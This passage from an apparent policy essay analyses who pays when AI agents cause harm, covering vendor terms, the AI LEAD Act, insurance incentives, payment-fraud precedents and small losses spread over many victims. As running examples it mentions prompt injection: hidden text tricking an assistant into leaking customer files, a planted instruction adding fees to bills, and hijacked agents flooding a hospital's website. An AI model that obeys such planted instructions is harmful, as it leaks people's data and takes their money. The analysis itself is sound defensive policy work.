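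Anthropic's indemnity also depends on its usage policy, which gives the policy some of the force of a regulation. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) reports that the version in effect since 12 November requires human oversight of high-impact decisions about people's rights and wellbeing. A deployer that omits this oversight may have to pay Anthropic's legal bills as well as its own. The deployer may also be exposed to what its users do, because the policy covers their use of a chatbot built on Anthropic's model.

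Meta's new commercial terms, which took effect on 30 October, are the most one-sided of 2026. The National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the clause under which business customers "are solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features. Dickinson Wright described the same terms, without naming Meta, as leaving customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Separate terms for Meta's business agents require the customer to indemnify Meta against claims arising from use of the agents. A shop whose agent misstated its refund policy on WhatsApp might therefore have to compensate the shopper and pay for Meta's lawyers too.

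### Whether bargaining puts duties in the right place

One defence of these terms is that businesses accept them. If a developer could prevent leaks more cheaply than its customers could, the customers should be willing to pay it a little more to take on the duty, and the contract would change. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) reports that customers usually bear the risk of an agent's actions "unless heavily negotiated", which implies that some large buyers do get better terms.

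The standard contract probably gives the right answer for the address rule, because it leaves the loss with the agency, which controls its own permissions. Model training is different. Extra training by the developer would save the agency $5,000 a year on its own losses, ten times the cost per deployer. But the agency has no practical way to find out how often hidden text misleads a model, so it cannot tell whether a supplier that charges more has done the training. It also cannot buy the training alone, because the training costs $5 million whether it benefits one deployer or 10,000, and each deployer would prefer the others to pay.

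Small customers also cannot negotiate their terms. A business that continues to use Meta's products commercially has accepted the new terms, and Meta told businesses that objected to stop using them. Public pressure can change such terms. Engadget's *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping* reports that Meta removed a reference to AI training from the same document after publishers protested. In November, OpenAI narrowed a clause that might have made businesses give up unrelated legal claims, hours after a reporter asked about it, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. Both disputes involved publishers, who have lawyers and an audience. A cap on damages for leaked customer files is less likely to attract public attention.

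Even well-informed companies with equal bargaining power would negotiate only over the losses they expect to bear. If the people in the files recovered nothing, the agency and its supplier could both gain by agreeing to do without the address rule, because the rule saves the agency less than it costs.

### The AI LEAD Act's limits on contracts

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a term because it is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair to a party that had little choice. Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act, the Durbin–Hawley bill in the U.S. Senate, would apply that idea to AI contracts by making certain terms unenforceable. A developer's contract with a deployer could not waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm for which the bill holds the developer responsible. The same rule would cover the terms and conditions that developers and deployers impose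 on others.

OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court, and the ban on ruling out a forum appears to be aimed at clauses like that. The twelve-month cap is harder to judge because the bill doesn't define "unreasonably". A cap that returns 0.6% of a loss looks unreasonable for a travel agency, but less so for a bank that accepted it in exchange for a lower price.

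The section restricts terms that limit the developer's liability, but it does not mention indemnities that the deployer gives the developer. A developer could therefore accept full liability to the emergency contact and then recover the money from the deployer. A court might treat this as a disguised waiver, but the text does not settle this.

The bill would let a deployer that has to pay in the developer's place recover the damages and its legal costs from the developer. But the deployer would be paying only because the developer could not be made to answer, so this right would often be worth very little.

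### How an insurer can influence security

Most deployers that cannot pass a loss back to a supplier can still pass it to an insurer. This may make them less careful because somebody else pays for their leaks, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it in several ways, but each has a weakness.

The simplest way for an insurer to encourage precautions is to charge careful firms less. The insurer needs to know which precautions work, but loss data are scarce. Suppose it covers 100 agencies that use the address rule, each with a 1% chance of a leak per year, and 100 that do not, each with a 3% chance. After one year, there is about a 22% chance that the agencies with the rule will have had at least as many leaks as the others. More years of data would show whether the rule works if the attacks stayed the same, but new models and new attacks can make the first year's figures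 useless by the third.

Insurers can also make a precaution a condition of cover. Competition weakens such conditions, because a broker can take the travel agency to a rival insurer with a shorter questionnaire. It also discourages insurers from paying for research into which controls work, because rivals can copy the resulting list.

The insurer also needs to check that the customer meets a condition. The agency might tick a box for the address rule, then switch the rule off when it blocks an urgent message to a hotel. An inspection would catch this, but it makes no sense to spend $5,000 inspecting a customer who pays a $3,000 premium. Cheap automatic checks would help, and a platform with access to the setting could confirm it to the insurer. The insurer might instead investigate only after a leak and refuse to pay if the rule was off. That gives the agency a strong reason to leave the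 rule on, but if the insurer does refuse, the agency may be unable to pay the victims.

Finally, the insurer can decline the risk. If it refuses to cover an assistant with access to every customer file, the agency might narrow that access. A general exclusion for AI has no such effect, because it applies however well the agency secures the assistant.

### When a discount pays for a control

Suppose victims recover all their losses, so a leak costs the agency $4 million. Suppose also that the agency buys a policy with a $250,000 deductible, the part of each loss it pays itself. Without the address rule, the insurer expects to pay 3% of $3.75 million, or $112,500 a year. It adds 30% for expenses and profit and charges $146,250. With the rule, the chance of a leak falls to 1%, and the same calculation gives a premium of $48,750.

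The rule is worth adopting if

D + (0.02 × $250,000) > $30,000,

where D is the discount, the second term is the agency's expected saving on deductibles, and $30,000 is the yearly cost of the rule. The discount must therefore exceed $25,000, or about 17% of the original premium.

| Insurance | Saved on premium | Saved on uninsured loss | Total saved | Adopts the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $80,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
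| Same premium for everyone | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | No |
| 10% discount | $14,625 | $5,000 | $19,625 | No |
| Discount that fully reflects the risk | $97,500 | $5,000 | $102,500 | Yes |

The second row shows moral hazard, since an agency that would have adopted the rule without insurance does not adopt it once insured. A token discount does not change that decision. A higher deductible would help, and at $1 million the discount would need to exceed only $10,000. But a small agency may buy insurance because it cannot pay $1 million itself.

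The first row assumes that the agency could pay $4 million. If it has only $600,000 and no insurance, the rule would save it at most $12,000 a year, so the agency would not adopt the rule. A policy priced to reflect the full risk would then make the agency more careful than liability alone would. But such an agency has little reason to pay $146,250 a year, or even $48,750, for protection against debts it could never pay. It may buy the policy only if a customer, a supplier or the law requires it.

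The discount also depends on how much the victims recover. If they recovered nothing, the policy would cover only the agency's own loss above the deductible, and a discount that fully reflected the risk would be $19,500. That discount plus the $5,000 saved on deductibles would be less than the rule costs. Insurance passes on the incentive that liability creates, so it does little for victims who never sue.

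### AI policies and AI exclusions

A deployer may already have some insurance cover without knowing how far it extends. If a prompt injection makes an assistant send an email, a cyber policy written for break-ins might pay for investigators, but the insurer could argue that nobody broke in because the assistant had permission to send it. It may also be unclear whether a general liability policy that never mentions AI covers harm caused by it.

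Insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Because the clauses are optional, a deployer has to read its own policy to find out whether it includes one.

Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists offerings in 2025 from Armilla, Testudo, AiShelter and the reinsurer Munich Re, and a programme that the insurer Chubb runs with Google Cloud. The paper also lists the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers insurance together with a security standard for AI agents. Tying cover to a standard is the approach most likely to change what deployers do, if the insurer checks that they meet it. An insurer that covers only AI also has a stronger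 reason to learn which precautions work, because it cannot offset losses on AI with profits from other kinds of insurance.

### When regulation by insurance works

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (December 2025), Cristian Trout examines when buying insurance reduces harm compared with liability alone, despite moral hazard. Trout works at AIUC and so has an interest in the answer, although the company did not fund the research.

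How much an insurer's supervision can help depends first on how distorted a firm's incentives were before it bought insurance. A firm that already bears its losses and judges them well has little to gain. Supervision can help more if the firm could not pay for the harm, expects the government to rescue it, or is run by people who are too optimistic about rare disasters. Trout finds less potential for improvement where customers suffer the harm and more where a catastrophe hits outsiders.

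The insurer must then reduce risk enough to outweigh the moral hazard it has introduced. Trout finds that insurers make more effort beforehand when a single loss could be enormous, because they cannot safely wait to learn from claims what is dangerous. They also tend to do better if they specialise, and better still if they are mutuals, which belong to the firms they insure. For AI, Trout recommends compulsory catastrophe cover for a few leading developers, ideally from one specialised mutual.

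On this account, the travel agency is a poor candidate because an ordinary insurer has limited reason to intervene. A leak would be serious but not catastrophic, the agency is one of thousands of similar customers, and a large insurer can raise everyone's premiums after a bad year. There would still be a problem for an insurer to correct, since the emergency contact is an outsider and the agency may be unable to compensate her.

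The American nuclear industry is Trout's most detailed example. A conventional insurer covered the plants' liability to third parties before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and there is evidence that it monitored them seriously, but this did not prevent the accident. Afterwards, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual that insures only its members. The institute's inspections now affect what each plant pays for insurance. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation and takes it as a sign that mutuals do better than ordinary insurers.

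The comparison is imperfect because the operators had just seen what one plant's accident could do to all of them, which would have made them more careful under any insurer. A federal regulator could also revoke their licences, and the institute once forced out a plant owner's senior executives by leaking damaging information to that regulator. Travel agencies have no such regulator for their email assistants, and a data leak at one agency will not close the others.

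### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging precedent. Sceptics of regulation by insurance, including the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, point to insurers that underprice risk to win market share and fail to coordinate with one another. Some insurers encourage policyholders to protect themselves from lawsuits by ticking boxes or hiding information. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff used cybersecurity as their precedent in a 2025 paper on the limits of liability and insurance in making AI safer.

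The best evidence that insurers can nonetheless make firms adopt a security control comes from ransomware, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. After claims rose sharply around 2020, many insurers raised their prices and began to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Security specialists had already recommended this control for years, so insurers may act late.

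It is harder to establish whether breaches became rarer as a result. Firms that buy insurance may already be more careful than firms that insurers reject, so a simple comparison of the two can be misleading. Many firms would also have adopted the control without an insurer, because the same attacks frightened them. The evidence supports the modest claim that insurers can spread a precaution once heavy losses have shown that it works. Few precautions for AI agents have that kind of track record yet.

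Insurers also have little direct influence on the developer. An insurer that pays the agency's claim can usually take over the agency's right to sue the software company, but the contract limits what it can recover to the same $24,000. The insurer could instead charge more to deployers whose assistants run on models that are easier to fool. Suppliers of those models would then lose customers, and a small travel agency would learn from its premium how easily its assistant's model can be fooled, which it could not have found out for itself.

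## Evidence from payment fraud, where liability has been reassigned

Nobody has yet measured whether companies secure their AI agents better when they have to pay for more of the harm. The closest evidence comes from payment fraud. Banks record the amount, date and destination of every payment, so stolen money is fairly easy to count, and the rule on who bears the loss has sometimes changed on a known date. Banks and shops also face much the same choice as the travel agency, between spending money on security and leaving somebody else with the loss.

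### Cash machines in America and Britain

The oldest case compares American and British banks in the early 1990s, when they ran similar cash machines under opposite rules. If an American customer denied making a withdrawal, her bank had to refund her unless it could prove that she was cheating. The Federal Reserve had introduced this rule after a court believed a customer over her bank's expert. British banks generally insisted that their systems were secure and that a customer who complained must therefore be mistaken or lying.

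American banks bore more of the losses from fraud than British banks did, yet they spent less on security and suffered less fraud. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson recalls in *Security Economics* that this puzzled him until Hal Varian suggested moral hazard. British banks did not have to pay for their customers' losses, so they grew careless, and an epidemic of fraud followed.

The frauds fit this explanation. Anderson surveyed failures in banks' systems in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* and found that most frauds exploited management failures and badly built systems, while few involved breaking codes. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) describes how some banks printed full account numbers on receipts. Some stored the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number, a flaw that customers could not have known about or fixed. A thief could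 put a stranger's account number on his own card and still use his own PIN.

British banks spent more than American banks and had worse results, which complicates the earlier formulas, where care is simply the amount spent, x. One likely reason is that a bank that has to refund disputed withdrawals learns where its system is failing, while a bank that dismisses the complaints may spend heavily on the wrong things. American banks put video cameras in many of their machines, which helped show who had made a withdrawal.

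British customers could sue their banks, but suing was rarely worth the expense. Anderson was an expert witness in a case in which 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million, or about £1,000 per claimant. *The Bank Fraud Resource Page* describes a later claimant, Alain Job, who failed to recover £2,000 and had to pay £15,000 towards the bank's costs. In Shavell's model, q, the probability that a party causing harm is sued, was close to zero.

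The two countries' police, courts and criminals also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the refund rule. Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* reports that the technology, at least, was much the same, and that British banks had higher fraud losses per head. If anything, the British figures were probably too low, because a bank that blames its customers' mistakes won't record their losses as fraud.

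### The American move to chip cards

Criminals can easily copy a card's magnetic strip. A chip produces a new code for every transaction, so copied data are nearly useless. In 2011 and 2012, the American card networks announced that they would use liability to get shops to accept chips. The bank that issued a card had usually borne the loss from fraud in shops. From 1 October 2015, the merchant would bear it if the issuer had supplied a chip card and the merchant had no terminal to read it. If both or neither had adopted chips, the issuer would still pay. Petrol stations had until October 2020 before the change applied to them.

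Merchants responded by installing chip terminals. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025), a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that the share of in-person debit card payments using both a chip card and a chip terminal rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by 80% at merchants with chip terminals. Hayashi's figures for debit cards, given in basis points (dollars of counterfeit fraud per $10,000 of in-person sales), are much less encouraging.

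| Debit networks | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-message (such as Visa, Mastercard and Discover) | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| Single-message (such as STAR, NYCE and Pulse) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

(Dual-message networks send separate messages to approve a payment and to settle it, while single-message networks do both at once.)

Visa's figure and Hayashi's can both be true, because Visa counted only merchants that had upgraded and Hayashi's rate covers all merchants. Suppose that in 2021 upgraded merchants took 85% of sales and had cut their fraud rate by 80%, from 9.0 to 1.8. The overall rate could still be 9.1 if the other 15% of sales had a rate of about 50. That is very high, but criminals with copied cards will go where the cards still work. Timing may also matter, since the overall rate had fallen by 2017 and then climbed back.

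Hayashi thinks card skimming explains part of the climb. Criminals fit hidden readers to cash machines, shop terminals and petrol pumps, copy the card's magnetic strip, and make a new card with a deliberately damaged chip. When a terminal can't read the chip, it may fall back on the strip. The issuer generally pays for this fraud, so a merchant with a chip terminal has little reason to refuse the card. But the evidence for skimming is incomplete, because the sharp rise in skimming in the available data came in 2022 and 2023, after Hayashi's fraud figures end.

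The new rule moved losses away from issuers. By 2021, merchants on the dual-message networks were losing 7.9 basis points to in-person fraud of all kinds, issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5. Issuers were losing less than in 2015 even though total in-person fraud had risen. Cardholders were losing more, and Hayashi can't explain why, since the rules protecting them had not changed.

The rule also encouraged only one precaution, the chip. Many countries combined the chip with a PIN, which stops a thief from using a stolen card. In America, the dual-message networks relied on signatures and dropped even those in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen cards on these networks almost tripled, from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.5 in 2021. On the single-message networks, which traditionally require a PIN, it rose only from 1.1 to 1.6. Merchants could buy chip terminals, but the networks decided whether to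 require PINs.

Hayashi had no comparison group of merchants that the rule did not cover, and some merchants may have upgraded before 2015 because the networks gave more than three years' notice. She also had to estimate what share of the debit payments in her data were made in person. France and Australia had counterfeit rates of only about 0.1 basis points in 2021, but they also used PINs, so the difference cannot be attributed to how each country introduced chips.

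Europe's earlier move to chip cards had also diverted fraud. In *Failures on fraud* (2008), Anderson compared it to a bulldozer "diverting flows of wickedness but not damming them". He and two colleagues had examined the PIN terminals most widely used in British shops and found them very easy to tamper with, although Visa had certified one of them as secure. A bank that supplied its merchants with cheap terminals saved millions at once, but the cards that criminals later copied came from many banks, so each bank bore only part of the losses caused by its own poor security.

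### Refunds for British scam victims

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending them money. From 2019, many British banks followed a voluntary code under which the sending bank refunded careful customers. The receiving bank generally paid nothing, even though it had given the criminal an account. On 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory for most domestic payments, up to £85,000 per claim, and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving firms. The regulator first proposed a limit of £415,000 but cut it after the industry objected, according to The Paypers' *UK banks pay GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims* (2026).

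Firms may deduct up to £100 from each claim and may refuse claims from grossly negligent customers, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover payments sent abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to find out what difference this had made. One firm that had not followed the old code told the evaluators that the rule could have raised its yearly losses from a fairly small sum to between £15 million and £20 million. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm began holding suspicious payments while it investigated them. Its losses were about 50% below the forecast. A large bank that had followed the code said it would have improved its checks on outgoing payments anyway, but that the 50:50 split had strengthened the case for spending on finding criminals' accounts.

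For banks that already refunded their customers, the split reduced the cost of each scam payment they sent. Frontier acknowledges that this could weaken those banks' incentive to stop such payments. But the incentive to watch incoming payments was new for every bank.

#### How the evaluators measured the fall

Frontier used monthly data from April 2023 to September 2025. It dated each scam by when the victim paid, and counted only scams reported within six months. It then compared the months up to December 2023, when the regulator published the final rule, with those from October 2024 onwards. The nine months in between formed a separate transition period, because firms were already preparing. Leaving out the seasonal terms, the regression is

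Y = α + β₁T + β₂P + error,

where Y is the month's scam losses, T is 1 in the transition period and 0 otherwise, and P is 1 after the rule took effect and 0 before. The full version also allows for higher losses between June and September. The estimate of β₂ is −£6.1 million a month, which is a fall of 21%, or £73 million a year.

Starting the transition three months earlier raises the estimated fall to £7.0 million a month, and starting it three months later lowers it to £5.5 million. Without the seasonal terms, the estimate is £7.7 million. The fall in recorded losses is therefore fairly robust. However, firms supplied their data between December 2025 and February 2026, before the latest scams had had the full six months to come to light, which would make the fall look somewhat larger than it was.

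It is much harder to say how much of the fall the rule caused. The rule applied to every firm at about the same time, so Frontier had no control group and looked instead at which firms improved most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates saw much smaller changes and sometimes no fall at all. A rule that worked would produce this pattern, but firms with unusually high fraud rates in one year often have lower rates later anyway. Frontier concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall. When the Payment Systems Regulator announced the results, it went further and said that losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy".

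The banking trade association UK Finance reported that losses from comparable scams *rose* by 20% in 2025, to £461 million. It dates each scam by when the firm closed the claim, which may be many months after the victim paid. Frontier attributes the difference to this delay. But when Frontier left out investment scams, which are among the slowest to surface, the losses UK Finance reported still rose by 21% between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2025. If scams really have become less costly, claims should start to fall as the older cases run out.

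#### Costs and displaced fraud

The fall in fraud must be weighed against what firms spent to achieve it and against scams that may have moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses from scam payments sent abroad rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics cannot tell how much of this increase the rule caused, so it also calculates the result if the rule caused all of it.

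| £ million a year | Least favourable | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Measured fall in scam losses | 73 | 73 |
| Firms' extra costs for prevention and administration | −56 | −44 |
| **Net benefit** | **17** | **29** |
| Assumed fall in scams not yet reported | 18 | 18 |
| Rise in scam payments sent abroad | −39 | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4** | **8** |

Frontier considers even the lower estimates cautious because they assume that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level, whereas AI tools and the growth of online payments might have pushed it up. However, the table leaves out the delays that stricter checks cause for honest customers and any scams that the rule diverted to cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses through those exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, but they were already growing before the regulator settled the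 rule and have fallen slightly since it took effect.

Firms refunded £173 million in the first year, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. By the regulator's figures, this was 88% of eligible losses. Frontier's figure is lower, at 65%, because it covers all confirmed scam losses, including many that firms did not have to refund. That share was 54% before the rule. At firms outside the old code, it rose from 16% to 35%.

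#### Whether refunds made customers careless

In the cash-machine case, moral hazard affected banks that did not have to pay. Here the concern was that customers who expected a refund would stop checking whom they were paying. One firm gave the example of someone buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful, but it had little data that could have shown such a change. The share of claims from repeat claimants was rising, but it had been rising before the rule too. Firms rejected about 3% of losses because the customer had not taken enough care, but nobody has comparable figures from before October 2024. The number of purchase scams, where firms most expected carelessness to show, rose by over 10%, but other things could explain the rise. Only 24% of people in a January 2025 survey knew about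 the rule, so few customers can have been relying on a refund, and any effect on how careful they are could grow as more people learn about it.

False claims are another risk. Firms suspected an average of 1,500 a quarter before the rule and 2,600 after it, although the whole increase came from the larger firms outside the old code. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false, but they find it hard to prove that a claim is false.

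### American cybercrime losses

Tyler Moore sorted the cybercrimes reported to the FBI by whether banks or other intermediaries are usually liable for the losses. In 2023, victims reported losses of $628 million from crimes for which intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud and identity theft, and $11.5 billion from crimes for which they usually are not, such as investment scams and fake invoices. Between 2021 and 2023, losses in the first group fell by 31%, while those in the second rose by 72%.

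Moore argues that banks are the least-cost avoider even for many crimes in the second group. A company may pay the first fake invoice it sees, but its bank has seen thousands and can look for unusual payments. Moore describes losing $789.99 to a scammer on PayPal. PayPal closed the case 18 minutes after it opened, because he had made the payment himself. The money didn't leave his bank until more than a day later, but PayPal did not suggest contacting the bank in its first messages. By the time a PayPal employee told him to, the payment had cleared.

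The large difference between the two groups doesn't show that liability caused it, because no rule changed and the groups consist of different crimes. Investment scams and fake business invoices account for about two thirds of the $11.5 billion. Their average reported losses were about $115,000 and $137,000, compared with about $13,000 for card and cheque fraud. Investment and invoice scams might cause larger losses no matter who was liable.

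Differences in reporting probably also exaggerate the gap. Someone whose bank has refunded a fraudulent card payment has little reason to tell the FBI, while someone who has lost her savings may report the loss in the hope of getting the money back. The categories also overlap, because a phishing email may lead to a loss that the victim reports under another category.

Cause could also run the other way. Lawmakers may have made banks liable for the frauds that banks were already good at stopping, and left customers to bear the losses from frauds that are hard to detect because the customer approves the payment. Moore's own explanation, that criminals moved to crimes that banks had less reason to fight, would also mean that liability prevented less fraud than the figures suggest, because some of it would have moved to the kinds for which banks were not liable.

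### Who wrote and enforced the rules

None of these cases is a good test of leaving liability to private lawsuits, because where payment companies came to bear more of the loss, a regulator or card network had usually decided in advance who would pay and for what.

| Case | Who wrote the rule | What decides who pays |
|---|---|---|
| American cash machines | The Federal Reserve, after a court case | Whether the bank can prove that the customer cheated |
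| American chip cards | The card networks | Whether the card has a chip and the merchant can read it |
| British scam refunds | The Payment Systems Regulator, under a 2023 Act | Which firms sent and received the money |

When a British scam victim reports the scam, her bank normally has five working days to refund her and can then collect half the money from the receiving firm. She doesn't have to sue or prove that her bank was careless. A merchant can see in advance that buying a terminal will free it from liability for counterfeit cards, and doesn't have to guess what a jury will consider reasonable. These rules remove much of the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues analysed. They also make payment much more likely than it was for British cash-machine customers, though still not certain. In the January 2025 survey, only 51% of recent scam victims had tried to get their money back.

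The rules were also enforceable because the parties needed access to the payment system. A shop that wants to take cards has to accept the networks' terms. The British regulator could require 23 firms to hand over detailed fraud data, which Frontier needed to estimate the fall in losses. Firms still applied the rule unevenly, and the regulator has promised to consult on more consistent treatment before the end of 2026.

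Reassigning liability has less influence over companies outside the payment system. Scams that begin on online platforms account for about 30% of losses, and those that begin with phone calls or texts account for another 31%, but platforms and telecom companies do not share the cost of refunds. The Paypers reports that banks have asked for them to be included. An AI liability rule that covered only deployers would leave out developers in the same way.

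### Whether the lesson carries over to AI

For a similar rule to work for AI deployers, the company that pays must have some control over the risk. A bank can delay a payment and close a criminal's account. The travel agency can limit its assistant's permissions but cannot retrain the model, just as merchants could install terminals but not require PINs. The losses must also be measurable in money. A stolen payment has a known amount, but there is no agreed price for the evenings the emergency contact spent on hold to her bank. Finally, it must be possible to identify who should pay, which is easy when a payment record names both banks and much harder when an unknown agent breaks into a server.

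AI harms meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| What the agent does | Who can control the risk | Can the loss be counted? | Can the victim find out who should pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a forged invoice | The deployer, through spending limits, and both banks | Yes | Yes, from the payment records |
| Emails customer files to a criminal | The deployer and the developer | Only partly, since fraud may follow months later | Only if she learns of the leak |
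| Breaks into a stranger's system unasked | Mainly the developer, and whoever gave the agent internet access | Partly, from repair and investigation bills | Often only if the company responsible comes forward |

A platform could apply the chip-card rule to leaked files. The travel agency would pay for the whole $4 million leak if it had switched off the address rule, and the software company would pay if the agency had left it on. The software company could check the setting in its records. Leaving the rule on would then save the agency 3% of $4 million, or $120,000 a year, at a cost of $30,000.

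This incentive is too strong, because the address rule prevents only $80,000 of expected loss a year. The other $40,000 would move to the software company. If exceptions raised the rule's cost to $100,000, the agency would still leave it on, even though it would cost more than the losses it prevented. Once the rule was on, the agency would have no further reason to keep sensitive files away from the assistant, just as merchants with chip terminals had little reason to turn away cards with damaged chips.

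The software company also has no reason to offer such terms, because under contracts like those of OpenAI and Anthropic it already owes the agency very little after a leak. The American card networks moved liability away from the banks that issued their cards, and merchants had to accept the change to keep taking those cards. A regulator or a group of large customers would probably have to insist on similar terms for software.

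Payments made by AI agents are the easiest place to apply the lesson, because banks already record them, but the current British scam rule may not cover them. It applies when a criminal deceives a *consumer* into sending money. If hidden text in an invoice tricks a consumer's agent into paying, it is unclear whether the consumer authorised the payment. In July 2026, the British Treasury asked how the rules on authentication, consent and liability should adapt to payments made by agents, according to Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026). Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* (2026) reports that the government seems to be aiming to bring the new regime into force by the end of 2028, but suggests that date could slip.

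## Harms spread thinly over many people

An AI agent can take a little money from each of many people, whereas a stolen payment usually has one victim, who can see the loss on her bank statement. Suppose a budgeting app runs an agent that pays its customers' bills, and an attacker plants an instruction that makes the agent add a $10 "processing fee" to 500,000 bills. The customers lose $5 million in total, but nobody loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer, and many will never notice.

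Other failures go unpaid for other reasons.

| What happens | Size of the loss | Does the victim notice? | Can she trace it? | Does the law count it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The budgeting agent adds $10 to 500,000 bills | $10 each | Often not | Yes, once she notices | Yes |
| The travel agency's assistant leaks 20,000 records | $150 each on average | Usually only if someone tells her | Seldom, if other companies have leaked the same details | Often not until a criminal misuses them |
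| Attackers hijack agents at 10,000 firms to flood a hospital's website | $2 million for the hospital, or $200 per firm | Yes | Only with great effort | Yes |

The hospital has a large loss and a strong reason to sue, but it would have to pursue 10,000 firms for $200 each. Those firms may not even know that anything happened, because their agents still work as usual.

Identity theft shows how common these obstacles are. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) cites a telephone survey in which 56% of victims did not know how the thief had got their details. It also cites an estimate that thieves took an average of $6,383 per victim in 2005, of which the victim lost only $422. Banks and merchants absorbed most of the rest.

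### A 2% chance of paying

Suppose one customer in five notices the $10 fee, and one in ten of those gets the money back from the app. The company then pays for 2% of the harm. In Shavell's model, q is the chance that the company pays for all of the harm. The model still applies here with q at 2%, because a company that cares only about its average costs treats a 2% chance of paying for all of the harm the same as always paying for 2% of it.

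Under the earlier formula, p(x) = e^(−x/10) with x in thousands of dollars, a company that expects to pay for the full $5 million spends 10 × ln(500) thousand dollars, or about $62,100, on care. One that expects to pay $100,000 spends 10 × ln(10) thousand dollars, or about $23,000.

| | Pays for all the harm | Pays for 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on care | $62,100 | $23,000 |
| Chance of the harm | 0.2% | 10% |
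| Expected harm | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Care plus expected harm | $72,100 | $523,000 |

The company saves about $39,000 and costs its customers an extra $490,000. With this formula, expected harm is $10,000 divided by q, the chance that the company pays, so halving q doubles the expected harm.

The fraud does less damage if the company loses money from it too. If it also cost the company $250,000 in investigations and departing customers, the company would spend about $35,600 on care, and the customers' expected loss would fall to about $143,000. That is still far too high, and few customers will leave an app over a fee they never notice.

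### Multiplying the damages

The 1/q multiplier described earlier would be 50 here, so the company would face a 2% chance of a $250 million award and would again spend $62,100.

Courts don't know q, because they see only the cases that somebody brought, but a rough guess is much better than no multiplier. If the court multiplied by 25 instead of 50, the company would spend $55,200 on care, and care plus expected harm would exceed the minimum by only about $3,000. If it multiplied by 100, the excess would be about $2,000.

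The law is a bigger obstacle. American courts award more than compensation mainly through punitive damages, which usually require conduct worse than carelessness. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action* lists the permissible ratio among the questions that a later ruling left unsettled. The Constitution probably allows a multiplier of ten, which is compensation plus punitive damages of nine times that amount. That multiplier would raise the company's spending to $46,100 and cut expected harm from $500,000 to $50,000.

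Raising the award from $5 million to $250 million would have no effect on a company worth only $5 million, because its expected loss is $100,000 either way.

Large awards also attract lawyers, which raises q and makes the multiplier too big. If q rose to 10% and the court still multiplied by 50, the company would spend $78,200, which is about $16,000 too much but tolerable compared with $490,000 of extra harm.

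### Getting into court

The victims of a leak have a harder time suing than the victims of the $10 fee, because many of them have not yet lost any money. To sue in an American federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) is the leading case on what counts as a concrete harm. TransUnion, a credit agency, marked people's files as a "potential match" for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers based only on their first and last names. A class of 8,185 people sued under a federal statute that sets damages for careless record-keeping. A jury awarded them $60 million, later reduced to $40 million (National Law Review, 2021). The Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them had standing, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to outsiders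 during the period at issue. At the reduced rate per person, those 1,853 people would receive about $9 million in total.

The other 6,332 class members argued that TransUnion might send out their files in future. The Court accepted that a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to prevent harm, but held that risk alone does not justify damages. Federal courts have cited the decision more than 5,000 times, according to *Revisiting TransUnion's Underused Standing Rule, 5 Years On* (Caldwell and Batalden, 2026).

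At least at first, the main harm from a data leak is the risk of misuse. In 2022 hackers took the driver's licence numbers of nearly 3 million people from Elephant Insurance. Four people sued, alleging that the hackers had typed publicly available details into an online quotation form, which filled in the licence numbers automatically. Judge Richardson (2025), in *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company*, let two of them continue because they said they had found their numbers on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. The other two had their numbers taken in the same breach, but the court did not accept the risk of misuse, their anxiety or the hours they spent checking accounts as grounds for damages. One claimant's complaint about extra spam calls failed because nobody alleged that the hackers had taken phone numbers.

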